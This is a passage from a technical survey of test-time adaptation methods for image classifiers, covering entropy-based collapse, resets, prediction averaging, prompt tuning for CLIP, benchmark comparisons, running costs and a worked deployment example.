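Collapse has the opposite symptom, with predictions concentrating on too few classes. An entropy-minimisation step makes confident predictions more confident, including wrong ones. If many of the wrong predictions share a class, the step also makes the model more likely to predict that class on later images, and the updates from those images then push the weights further in the same direction.

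Niu and colleagues tested adaptation on the group-normalised ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the model gradually assigned every image to one class. The gradient's size rose suddenly as this collapse began, then dropped almost to zero. At severity 3, the gradients stayed stable and adaptation worked.

The final drop follows from the negative gradient of Tent's entropy loss with respect to a logit, $p_k[\log p_k + H(p)]$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Further entropy steps therefore can't undo a collapse.

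An average over corruptions can hide the failure. When the images arrived sorted by class, Tent's mean accuracy on the transformer was 47.3%, well above the source model's, but its accuracy was only 1.4% on shot noise, 7.7% on snow and 12.0% on frost. Niu and colleagues restarted the model for each corruption in that test. In the mixed stream, a single collapse affects all later predictions, which helps to explain why Tent scored only 16.5%.

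Falling entropy is a poor warning sign, because entropy also falls when adaptation works. Lim and colleagues average the logits over a batch, apply the softmax to get $\hat{p}$, and compute

$$C = \sum_k \hat{p}_k \log \hat{p}_k.$$

With 1,000 classes, this concentration is about $-6.9$ when $\hat{p}$ is uniform and 0 when one class has all the probability. On a difficult stream, its correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.88. *Adapt in the Wild* monitors feature inequity, which is how far the entropy of the prediction for the batch's mean feature vector falls below its maximum. If the last layer is linear, classifying the mean feature vector is the same as averaging the logits, so inequity equals $C + \log 1000$ and the two papers' signals differ only by a constant. In *Adapt in the Wild*, inequity grew faster and faster during the early steps of a run that later collapsed.

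A batch that actually contains few classes also has a high concentration, so Lim and colleagues compare each value with its moving average instead of a fixed limit.

### Filtering, sharpness and feature penalties

SAR changes Tent's update in three ways:

1. It skips images whose entropy is above $0.4\log 1000 \approx 2.76$, since many of these produce large, unreliable gradients.
2. It moves the weights $\Theta$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction $g$ that raises entropy fastest, to $\Theta + \rho\, g/\lVert g\rVert$. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where a bad step changes the entropy little.
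3. It restores the source model if a moving average of the entropy falls below a small threshold.

On the transformer, Tent's accuracy averaged 37.2% over the three difficult settings. Filtering raised this to 52.9%, the sharpness-aware step to 55.8% and the reset to 57.1%. The reset happened only three times in all the experiments with SAR, but on snow images sorted by class it raised accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1%. Clipping large gradients was a poor substitute, because a limit low enough to prevent collapse also prevented most of the learning.

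SAR² adds a penalty on inequity and another on correlations between features. It computes both from a running average feature vector for each class, so they work even with one image per batch. SAR² also uses learning rates four to five times those of SAR, which may account for some of its gains.

*Adapt in the Wild* includes a harder test, in which the model adapts to all 15 corruptions in turn, sorted by class, with no restart between them. The accuracies in percent were:

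| Method | ResNet-50, group norm | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| MEMO | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| Tent | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| EATA | 23.1 | 15.7 |
| DeYO | 9.7 | 43.2 |
| ROID | 39.6 | 56.8 |
| SAR | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| SAR² | 49.3 | 63.4 |

ROID repeatedly blends the adapted weights with those of the source model. SAR and DeYO avoid collapse in many shorter tests, but here the ResNet performed worse with either method than with no adaptation. Good results on separate corruptions are weak evidence that a method can run unattended.

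### Long streams and periodic resets

The simplest protection is to restore the source model at fixed intervals. RDumb, published in 2023, does this every 1,000 batches. Lim and colleagues compared it with their own method, ASR, which resets only when the concentration exceeds its moving average. ASR restores only the layers nearest the output, and it restores more of them when the excess is larger. It also pulls important weights back towards their values from earlier in the stream.

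Their main benchmark fades one ImageNet corruption into another over a long stream, at three levels of difficulty. It is a much harsher test of stability than the 256-batch stream in which Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse: some of the accuracy curves run to 110,000 batches. The accuracies in percent for a batch-normalised ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
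| ETA, no resets | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, periodic resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Periodic resets give ETA most of the available gain, except on the hard stream. On a vision transformer, they raised ETA's mean accuracy over the three levels from 26.7% to 44.6%, compared with 45.6% for ASR. ROID already limits how far its weights can move, so periodic resets improve its accuracy only on the hard stream and slightly reduce it elsewhere.

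Each full reset discards what the model has learned, and accuracy drops until the model adapts again. Resets at a fixed interval can also come at the wrong times. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied the length of each corruption on a hard stream, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

The size of ASR's lead is less certain than the lead itself. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small part of a hard stream, where the lead is largest. The only fixed interval they tested within ASR was 20,000 steps, so a better interval might have closed some of the gap.

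Unnecessary resets seem to do little harm. In one test, a lower threshold caused more resets while the model was still adapting correctly, and accuracy improved. An operator who is unsure of the threshold should probably err toward more resets.

### Treating each image separately

Prediction averaging and episodic MEMO avoid all of these failures because each prediction depends only on the source model, the image and its random copies. Reordering the stream therefore doesn't change the predictions, and one bad update can't affect the next image. MEMO's scores in the first table differ by at most 0.1 points across the three settings. Averaging wasn't part of these experiments, but the same reasoning applies if the batch-normalisation layers use their stored statistics. If they instead compute statistics on a batch containing copies of several images, the images affect each other's predictions.

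The drawback is that neither method can learn from the stream, so the thousandth foggy photograph gets no benefit from the 999 before it. This contributes to the 28-point gap between MEMO and SAR² noted earlier. MEMO is also much slower. On the group-normalised ResNet-50, it took 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 110 for Tent and 226 for SAR².

Letting MEMO's updates accumulate doesn't solve this, because the model then tends to give every image the same label. Zhang and colleagues suggested adapting only the batch-normalisation parameters or keeping the weights close to the original ones. Tent updates only normalisation parameters and still collapses, so the first suggestion is unlikely to be enough by itself. ROID's results give more support to the second.

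## Averaging and adaptation in vision-language models

On some networks, prediction averaging performs so similarly to MEMO that the gradient step may not be worth the extra computation. Researchers have debated this most directly in work on vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with text.

### CLIP and test-time prompt tuning

CLIP, the usual model in this work, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a feature vector, and training on millions of captioned images has made the vectors of matching pictures and captions similar. To classify a picture, one puts each class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a lighthouse" and picks the class whose text vector $t_k$ has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector $v$. The class probabilities are

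$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}.$$

With a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01 and two classes, similarities of 0.25 for "lighthouse" and 0.24 for "water tower" give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Classifying images this way is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images labelled with these classes.

The text vectors do the job of a last layer's weights, so changing the prompt changes the classifier. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, use this to apply MEMO's objective to CLIP. Their method, TPT, works as follows:

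1. Make 63 random crops and flips of the test image, and add the original.
2. Classify all 64 versions and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, which is six versions.
4. Average the six predictions and take one gradient step to lower the marginal entropy, changing only the vectors that stand for the words "a photo of a".
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

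Shu and colleagues added the selection in step 3 because a random crop can miss the object. They tune the prompt instead of the weights to avoid distorting what CLIP has already learned. TPT raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.6 points on average under natural distribution shifts, and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A. However, the selection is relative, so it keeps six versions even if CLIP has low confidence on all 64.

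### A vote in place of the gradient step

In *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) argue that the gradient step is unnecessary. Their method, ZERO, makes and selects copies as TPT does, then counts each copy's top class as one vote. The name comes from setting the temperature to zero, which gives each copy's top class a probability of 1. ZERO breaks ties using the next most confident copies. Despite the paper's title, ZERO is a form of prediction averaging, since it changes neither the weights nor the prompt.

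The argument is that tuning the prompt rarely changes the top class of the average prediction, and that the average prediction is more accurate than the prediction on the original image. If both hold, the untuned average should do at least as well as TPT.

For the first step, Farina and colleagues prove that the class $\hat{c}$ that the average favours before tuning is still the one it favours afterwards. They assume that tuning brings the marginal entropy to its global minimum of zero and that the probability of $\hat{c}$ stays above zero. At zero entropy only one class has any probability, so that class must be $\hat{c}$.

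The proof is correct, but it assumes almost all of what it needs to show, because one gradient step doesn't bring the entropy to zero. Suppose a step changes the average from (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) to (0.44, 0.46, 0.10). The entropy falls from 1.01 to 0.95 and the first class loses only 0.01, yet the predicted class changes. Such a switch is unlikely because the gradient of the marginal entropy never pushes down the average's top class on any copy. It is still possible because the gradient can push up a class with a similar probability by more.

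Farina and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the top class of the average before and after TPT's update. It stayed the same for 96.8% of the images in ImageNet-R, 95.7% in ImageNet and 91.2% in a set of sketches. Even among the tenth of ImageNet images with the least certain averages, it stayed the same more than 82% of the time.

The second step is weaker because it relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns independent votes between two options. If the prediction for each of seven copies is wrong with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 0.29. If the predictions are always wrong together, the majority is still wrong with probability 0.4, so voting doesn't help. Predictions for crops of one photograph fall between these two cases, and Farina and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation.

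The ZERO paper also tested the claim on data, but by pooling predictions for *different* photographs with the same label. Errors on photographs of different lighthouses have more varied causes than errors on six crops of one photograph, so the test probably overstates the benefit of averaging copies. The two-class formula can also be too pessimistic. CLIP is wrong on 52% of ImageNet-A, so the formula predicts that voting does harm there. But ZERO gained almost 12 points, which is possible because wrong votes can be spread over many classes.

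Voting is meant to counter overconfidence. After augmentation and selection, CLIP's confidence exceeded its accuracy by much more than on the original images, although its error rate fell or stayed about the same. Counting votes prevents a few overconfident copies from outweighing the rest, which can happen when probabilities are averaged. Farina and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the augmentations, but selection probably contributes too, since they measured only the copies with the most confident predictions.

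### Results on ImageNet-R

These are the ImageNet-R accuracies in percent that Farina and colleagues report for one CLIP architecture (ViT-B/16) with two sets of trained weights. One is OpenAI's release and the other comes from LAION-2B, an open collection of captioned images:

| Method | OpenAI weights | LAION-2B weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one prompt | 73.98 | 78.83 |
| Zero-shot, several hand-written prompts | 77.65 | 80.41 |
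| TPT | 77.06 | 80.40 |
| ZERO | 77.22 | 80.59 |
| ZERO, several hand-written prompts | 80.75 | 82.42 |

With OpenAI's weights, ZERO beats TPT by 0.16 points, or about 50 of the 30,000 images. This small gap supports the claim that voting does as well as tuning, but not that it does better. Combining several prompts, without augmented copies, beats both methods on the OpenAI weights and matches TPT on the others. ZERO improves accuracy about as much with several prompts as with one, so the two techniques seem to correct different errors.

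The strongest argument for ZERO is that it uses far less time and memory than TPT. It took 0.06 seconds per image and 1.4 GB of memory, compared with 0.57 seconds and 17.7 GB for TPT, which has to run the text encoder for all 1,000 classes and backpropagate through it. Farina and colleagues tuned one setting, the percentage of copies to keep, and chose 30% after validation on ImageNet. With TPT's 10%, accuracy on ImageNet-R was almost the same, at 77.28%.

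ZERO can also lower accuracy. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it reduced accuracy from 42.0% to 34.3%, while TPT raised it slightly to 42.9%. The claim that the average beats the single prediction is therefore false for one of the datasets that Farina and colleagues tested.

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, also concluded that prompt learning isn't needed. Their method, MTA, weights each copy instead of applying a confidence threshold. It looks for the point where the copies' image vectors are most densely packed and, in the same optimisation, gives more weight to the copies near that point. A crop of empty sky, whose vector is far from the rest, should then count for little, however confident CLIP is about it. They report gains across 15 datasets without any training.

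### A benchmark with shared settings

Papers on these methods often copy competing methods' scores from earlier papers, which may have used different model weights or prompts. To remove such differences, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran eight episodic and seven online methods in one code base in *The Illusion of Progress?*. All the methods started from the same weights and prompt, "a photo of a". The episodic methods all received batches of one mildly altered view and 63 AugMix copies, while the online methods received the images one at a time in a fixed order.

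The table gives their accuracies in percent for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and for SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. The fine-grained columns average ten datasets of such things as flowers, cars and aircraft:

| Method | CLIP: ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Fine-grained | SigLIP: ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 56.1 | 21.8 | 55.8 | 89.3 | 45.1 | 73.9 |
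| TPT | 59.0 | 26.5 | 57.8 | 89.9 | 46.7 | 74.1 |
| MTA | 58.4 | 27.8 | 56.8 | 90.9 | 58.0 | 73.4 |
| ZERO | 57.8 | 29.9 | 55.8 | 90.5 | 61.8 | 71.4 |

TPT, the oldest of the three methods, is the best on ImageNet-R with CLIP but the worst with SigLIP. With SigLIP, ZERO leads by a wide margin on ImageNet-A but lowers fine-grained accuracy by 2.5 points. The near-tie that Farina and colleagues reported on ImageNet-R therefore doesn't hold for every model, though none of the three methods leads consistently. Sheng and colleagues conclude that later episodic methods improve little on TPT.

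All three methods beat the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R by at most 3 points. The main tables leave out two simple baselines: a plain average over all 64 views, without selection or voting, and the use of several hand-written prompts, which did so well in Farina and colleagues' experiments. In a separate test on a dataset of textures, Sheng and colleagues found that using several prompts raised zero-shot accuracy by 0.9 points and ZERO's by 3.1.

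Shared settings can also put a method at a disadvantage. Sheng and colleagues used each method's recommended hyperparameters, but Farina and colleagues developed ZERO with crops and flips, not AugMix. The best fraction of augmented copies to keep may differ between the two kinds of augmentation.

### Calibration after adaptation

Sheng and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and other aspects of reliability. They found that gains in accuracy often came with lower reliability.

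This is expected for calibration. TPT's objective rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. If ZERO's vote shares are read as probabilities, six agreeing copies give a confidence of 100%, even if their shared answer is wrong. C-TPT, a variant of TPT with an extra loss term to protect calibration, was somewhat less accurate in the benchmark, scoring 57.8% on ImageNet-R with CLIP compared with TPT's 59.0%.

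*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a correction that leaves accuracy unchanged. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy than the zero-shot prediction for the same image, the method divides the adapted logits by the smallest temperature that raises the entropy to the zero-shot level. For example, if adaptation changes probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.10 and 0.90, a temperature of about 2.6 gives 0.30 and 0.70, which keeps the adapted answer but restores the zero-shot confidence of 0.70.

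The correction relies on the zero-shot model's uncertainty being about right. Farina and colleagues offer some support for this, having found calibration errors below 0.1 for zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it. But if corruption makes the zero-shot model overconfident, the correction will keep that overconfidence.

### How well entropy selects copies

TPT takes a gradient step and ZERO does not, but both use entropy to choose their copies. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) varied the selection, the averaging and the gradient step one at a time. On ImageNet-A, selection added 18.94 points, the way of combining the copies added 2.13, and the gradient step subtracted 0.03.

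Selection raised accuracy from about 40% to 59%. Zero-shot CLIP scored 47.9% on ImageNet-A in Farina and colleagues' experiments, so using random crops without selection may well be less accurate than using no crops. This is plausible because the crops can be as small as 8% of the picture.

The audit's result for the gradient step doesn't contradict TPT's gain of 6.9 points on the same dataset, because the audit answers with the average prediction, while TPT classifies the original image. In TPT, the copies influence the answer only through the tuned prompt, so removing the gradient step would remove the whole gain. A user can drop the step only if they answer with the average or the vote. Sukumar and Thayasiyam also tried MEMO's gradient step, which improved the average prediction in none of 54 configurations. This is consistent with MEMO's gains in earlier sections, since MEMO also classifies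 the original image.

Their analysis also helps explain why the average changes so little. If the model assigns all the probability for a copy to one class, that copy contributes nothing to the gradient of the marginal entropy. TPT therefore selects the copies that can change the prompt least, because it keeps the most confident ones.

#### Errors that a better selection could fix

Sukumar and Thayasiyam then looked at reducible errors, where the averaged answer is wrong although at least one of the 64 copies gives the right class. Between 49% and 73% of all errors were of this kind. They measured how often entropy ranks a randomly chosen correct copy above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

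| Images | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| Reducible errors only | 0.503 | 0.501 |

Selecting images on which the average failed could itself bias the test against entropy, because the confident copies determine that average. To guard against this, Sukumar and Thayasiyam split each image's copies at random, used one half to identify the reducible errors and measured the ranking on the other half. The results hardly changed.

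They also compared accuracy on these errors. Keeping random copies gave 17.2%, keeping the lowest-entropy copies gave 20.2%, and an oracle that used the true labels to choose gave 84.0%. Entropy therefore recovered

$$\frac{20.15-17.17}{84.03-17.17} \approx 4.5\%$$

of what the oracle did, or about one-twentieth.

The split removes chance effects of particular crops, but both halves still come from the same image. If CLIP confidently mistakes a certain lighthouse for a water tower, it will tend to do so in both halves. The audit therefore shows that entropy helps little with the errors that remain after entropy selection, while the first row of the table shows that it is a useful filter overall. The oracle is also a generous standard, because CLIP may classify one of the 64 crops correctly by chance, and no practical rule could be expected to find that crop.

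Entropy also ignores which class a prediction favours, so it can't separate a confident correct copy from an equally confident wrong one.

#### Selecting by crop size

The size of each crop is a different kind of information that is already available to the program. Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked each image's copies by entropy and by crop area, with larger crops ranked higher, then combined the two rankings. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 77.3% to 78.7%, and the mean over 15 datasets rose from 63.2% to 64.2%. Tsallis entropy, a different entropy formula, reached 77.8% and 63.6% on the same two measures without using crop size.

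The paper tunes the weight of each ranking and the number of copies to keep on labelled images from the same dataset, but leaves the entropy baseline at its published settings. Some of the one-point gain may come from that tuning, which a user without labels could not repeat. The paper also describes a "label-free" measurement that predicts which datasets will benefit, but it measures how well crop area separates correctly classified copies from misclassified ones, which requires labels.

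### Renditions and corruptions

All the figures above for drawings, sculptures and other renditions come from ImageNet-R. On that benchmark, selecting confident copies usually improves CLIP's results by one to three points. A vote without gradients is about as good as TPT on one image encoder and about a point worse on another. ImageNet-R is a milder test for CLIP than for a classifier trained only on ImageNet's photographs, because the captioned web images CLIP was trained on probably include many drawings and paintings.

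The studies comparing tuning with voting report no results on corrupted images. Farina and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues, and Sukumar and Thayasiyam all tested on ImageNet, four natural variants of it and a group of fine-grained datasets, but not on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. Elsewhere, *Uniformity First* (2025) proposes a method for adapting vision-language models to corrupted images.

The rendition results are a poor guide to performance on corrupted images, since averaging helped all four of Zhang and colleagues' networks on ImageNet-R but harmed all four on ImageNet-C. Keeping only the six most confident of the 64 predictions might prevent some of that harm by discarding the worst copies. It could also fail, because a crop can remove a distracting background but not blur, and when all 64 predictions are poor, the six most confident may be wrong too.

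## Choosing a method and testing it

No method does best on every network and every kind of shift, so the choice depends on the model, the images and the time available. The order of these five questions matters because an early answer can rule out most of the methods that would otherwise need comparing later.

1. May the user change the model? If an interface returns only probabilities, or a regulator has approved one fixed set of weights, prediction averaging is the only option. It works best with transformations that the model met in training, preferably ones selected on labelled clean images. Unselected copies have a poor record on ImageNet-C, so using the source model as it is remains a real alternative.
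2. Does the model have batch-normalisation layers? If so, try new statistics first. They need no gradients, and on ordinary ResNet-50s they supply most of MEMO's gain on ImageNet-C. Networks pretrained on enormous collections are the main exception. Without these layers, the candidates are averaging, MEMO and the online entropy methods.
3. Do images arrive singly, or in batches from one source? For single images, mix the new statistics with the stored ones, with $N=16$ as a starting point. A batch of 64 or more images with one corruption and a normal mix of classes can supply its own statistics. A long stream of such batches may justify an online method such as EATA or SAR, with resets to guard against collapse.
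4. Is the shift a common corruption, a change of style, or merely a set of hard photographs? New statistics suit corruptions. Averaging and MEMO suit hard photographs, which have little in common for a batch to reveal. Results on styles are too mixed for a general rule.
5. How much time is there per image? New statistics add little to the time for one prediction, while 64 copies can multiply it by thirty or more.

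The difficulty with styles is clear from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, who ran the same methods on several kinds of shift. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. These are errors in percent:

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.5 | 39.2 | 12.8 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 27.6 | 39.6 | 19.0 |
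| Tent, online | 22.7 | 37.6 | 17.9 |
| MEMO | 39.4 | 37.6 | 10.8 |

New statistics removed nearly a third of the errors on PACS and none on Office-Home, although both are collections of pictures in different styles. On CIFAR-10.1, which has no corruption, they did considerable harm, while MEMO helped. Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to choose settings for Tent and MEMO, so the rows for those two methods show best-case results. That may be why MEMO gained 1.6 points on Office-Home here but lost a point in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues.

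### Running times and memory

The ResNet-50 times given earlier come from a server with four Intel Xeon processors and one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.025 seconds per image on it for single-image batch-norm adaptation. Going from four copies to 64 raised the time per image from 0.06 to 0.77 seconds for averaging and from 0.10 to 0.97 for MEMO. Assuming time grows linearly between those points, each extra copy adds about 12 milliseconds for averaging and 15 for MEMO. A user with 0.2 seconds per image could run about 15 copies for averaging or 10 for MEMO.

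Making the copies in parallel instead of one after another would speed up both methods, but it wouldn't speed up MEMO's gradient step. MEMO could then be several times slower than averaging, rather than a quarter slower.

Much slower hardware changes which methods are practical. Dong, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *LeanTTA*, ran a ResNet-18 on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small computer. Their own method mixes one image's statistics with the stored ones, makes no gradient step and resets after every image. They tested it on ImageNet-C with the corruption changing at every image (abrupt) and with gradual changes:

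| Method | Images per batch | Accuracy, abrupt (%) | Accuracy, gradual (%) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 44.7 |
| Tent | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 48.0 |
| Tent | 64 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 101.1 |
| EATA | 64 | 37.0 | 46.7 | 100.3 |
| LeanTTA | 1 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 44.7 |

LeanTTA took 0.21 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for the source model. A version with 8-bit weights needed only 11.2 MB. Adapting only the earlier half of the network and merging the later normalisation layers into the convolutions before them cut the time by about a third but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. EATA did much better under gradual shifts, but it needed batches of 64 and more than twice the memory.

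*BoTTA* (2025) found smaller differences in memory use on a Raspberry Pi 4B, where SHOT's peak was only 8% higher than the unadapted model's. Memory use depends on the method, the batch size and what the measurement includes, so it has to be measured on the device that will run the model.

### Streams that do not wait

Benchmarks usually let a method finish with one batch before the next arrives. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a stream that delivers batches as fast as the source model can classify them. A method that takes $k$ times as long adapts to only one batch in $k$, and the most recently adapted model classifies the batches in between.

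Batch-norm adaptation kept up with the stream. Tent had a $k$ of 3 and MEMO a $k$ of 54. DDA, which cleans each image with a diffusion model before classifying it, had a $k$ of 810. These are a ResNet-50's errors in percent on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Batch-norm adaptation, mixed with stored statistics | 66.7 | 66.7 |
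| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 64.4 | 82.0 |

MEMO loses almost all of its gain. It resets after each image, so the 53 images it misses get the source model's prediction, and the 5.7-point gain shrinks to $5.7/54 \approx 0.1$. The same formula would apply to prediction averaging, which Alfarra and colleagues did not test. Online methods lose less because the images they miss still benefit from earlier updates.

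(The paper's text has batch-norm adaptation beating SAR at constant speed, but its table has SAR ahead by 3.3 points, and SAR's 15 separate errors do average 63.4%.)

The ranking of methods depends on the speed of the stream. SAR beat Tent when the stream was at least eight times slower than the source model, and Tent won when it was at most four times slower. EATA was best at every speed tested. A full-speed stream is a harsher test than necessary for a device that takes one picture a minute, since even MEMO would finish in time. The useful measure is the time between images divided by the time the method needs per image.

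### Choosing settings without labels

Zhao and colleagues varied Tent's learning rate and number of steps on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, and bad choices lowered accuracy by as much as 59.2%. Even when an oracle used the true labels to pick the best number of steps for each batch, accuracy fell quickly after rising over the first several batches. A model fitted closely to one batch is a worse starting point for the next, so the best number of steps for the current batch can reduce accuracy over the whole stream.

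Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared several rules for choosing settings. These are accuracies in percent on ImageNet-C, where the source model scored 18.0%. Tent and EATA received batches of ten:

| Settings chosen by | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 1.5 | 2.0 | 22.6 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | 31.1 | 14.6 | 23.9 |
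| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3 | 32.3 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy on all test images | 31.4 | 36.0 | 25.0 |

Choosing the model with the lowest entropy picks out collapsed models, because their entropy is very low. MEMO is the safest method to tune because it resets after each image, but its best score is well below Tent's score with 100 labels.

A hundred labeled images are too few to tell two good settings apart, because at an accuracy of 30% the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, or about 4.6 points. They are enough to reject a setting that scores 2%, and most of the benefit of having labels probably comes from rejecting settings that bad.

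Settings can also stop working on a longer stream. When Cygert and colleagues ran Tent on a stream that repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, it scored 28.7% with settings taken from ImageNet-C and 60.4% with the best settings.

The source model matters as much as the settings. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with five kinds of augmentation, including AugMix. AugMix made networks more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation, and adaptation added little. Fully trained AugMix networks were still among the most accurate after adaptation. A large gain from adaptation can therefore mean the source model was weak, so a comparison should report the final accuracy as well as the gain.

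### A test protocol

The following procedure would compare averaging with adaptation on equal terms. It requires a labelled benchmark, such as ImageNet-C, and the model that the user intends to deploy.

1. Draw the augmented copies of each image once, save them, and give the same copies to averaging and to MEMO.
2. Make three kinds of prediction (on the original image, averaged over the copies, and after MEMO's update), each with stored and with adapted statistics. The six results include averaging with adapted statistics, the missing control in the published comparisons. A model without batch normalisation needs only three.
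3. Tune on corruptions kept out of the test. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions for this, with the chosen settings then fixed for every other dataset. Try the same number of settings for each method, and publish the rule that chose among them.
4. Report every corruption at every severity, and the share of conditions that each method made worse, which a mean error conceals.
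5. Report accuracy on clean images, since a deployed model will meet many of them.
6. For online methods, add a stream with mixed corruptions, one sorted by class and one much longer than the tuning stream, without resetting the model between corruptions unless the method does so itself.
7. Time everything on the intended hardware, and repeat the test at the speed at which images will arrive.

Real images may have several corruptions at once, which the standard benchmarks leave out. In *BoTTA*, the most accurate method scored 79.9% on CIFAR-10-C images with one corruption and 39.1% on images with three.

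Small differences need a paired comparison, which counts the images that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that on $n = 10{,}000$ images, MEMO corrects $b = 500$ of averaging's mistakes and makes $c = 460$ new ones. Its lead is 0.40 points. The standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.31 \text{ points},$$

so the lead could easily be chance. Several of the published gaps between averaging and MEMO are about this size.

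### A camera that sends single images

Suppose a roadside camera sends a photograph every two seconds to a server like the one Zhang and colleagues used. Most pictures are sharp, but some are badly blurred. The model is an ordinary ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, and the operator may change it.

Even MEMO with 64 copies finishes within two seconds on that server, so all the methods are fast enough. Tent and batch statistics are unsuitable because the images arrive one at a time, and collecting them into batches would mix sharp pictures with blurred ones. The remaining options are single-image batch-norm adaptation, averaging and MEMO.

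Single-image statistics are the natural first choice. In tests by Khurana and colleagues, this method more than doubled accuracy on the most severe motion blur, from 7.2% to 15.5%, but the model still got most of these images wrong.

Averaging is riskier because of its reversal under strong blur. The ResNet-26 results on defocus blur give a rough idea of the trade-off. Averaging lowered the error by 1.9 points at severity 1 and raised it by 4.2 points at severity 5. If a share $q$ of the pictures is badly blurred and the rest are like the mildest blur, averaging helps overall only if

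$$1.9\,(1-q) > 4.2\,q,$$

which means $q$ below about 31%. For MEMO, with a gain of 1.8 points and a loss of 2.3, the limit is about 44%. These limits come from tiny CIFAR images and a different network, so the operator should not use them as thresholds. They do show that a method can improve the camera's overall accuracy while making its worst pictures worse.

Zhang and colleagues suggest saving time by running MEMO only when the model's confidence is low. That rule could be a mistake for this camera. Blur tends to lower confidence, so the rule would run MEMO on the badly blurred pictures, where its update is most likely to do harm, and skip many of the mildly blurred ones, where it helps. It would be better to measure sharpness directly and use averaging or MEMO only on the sharper pictures.

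To check this, the operator should label sharp and blurred pictures separately, because a random sample of 100 might contain only 20 blurred ones. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would be 11 points with 20 blurred pictures and 2.5 points with 400. The operator should start with single-image statistics and add averaging or MEMO for the sharper pictures only if that improves accuracy on the labelled ones. If accuracy on the blurred pictures stays near 15%, it is probably better to discard them and wait two seconds for the next picture.
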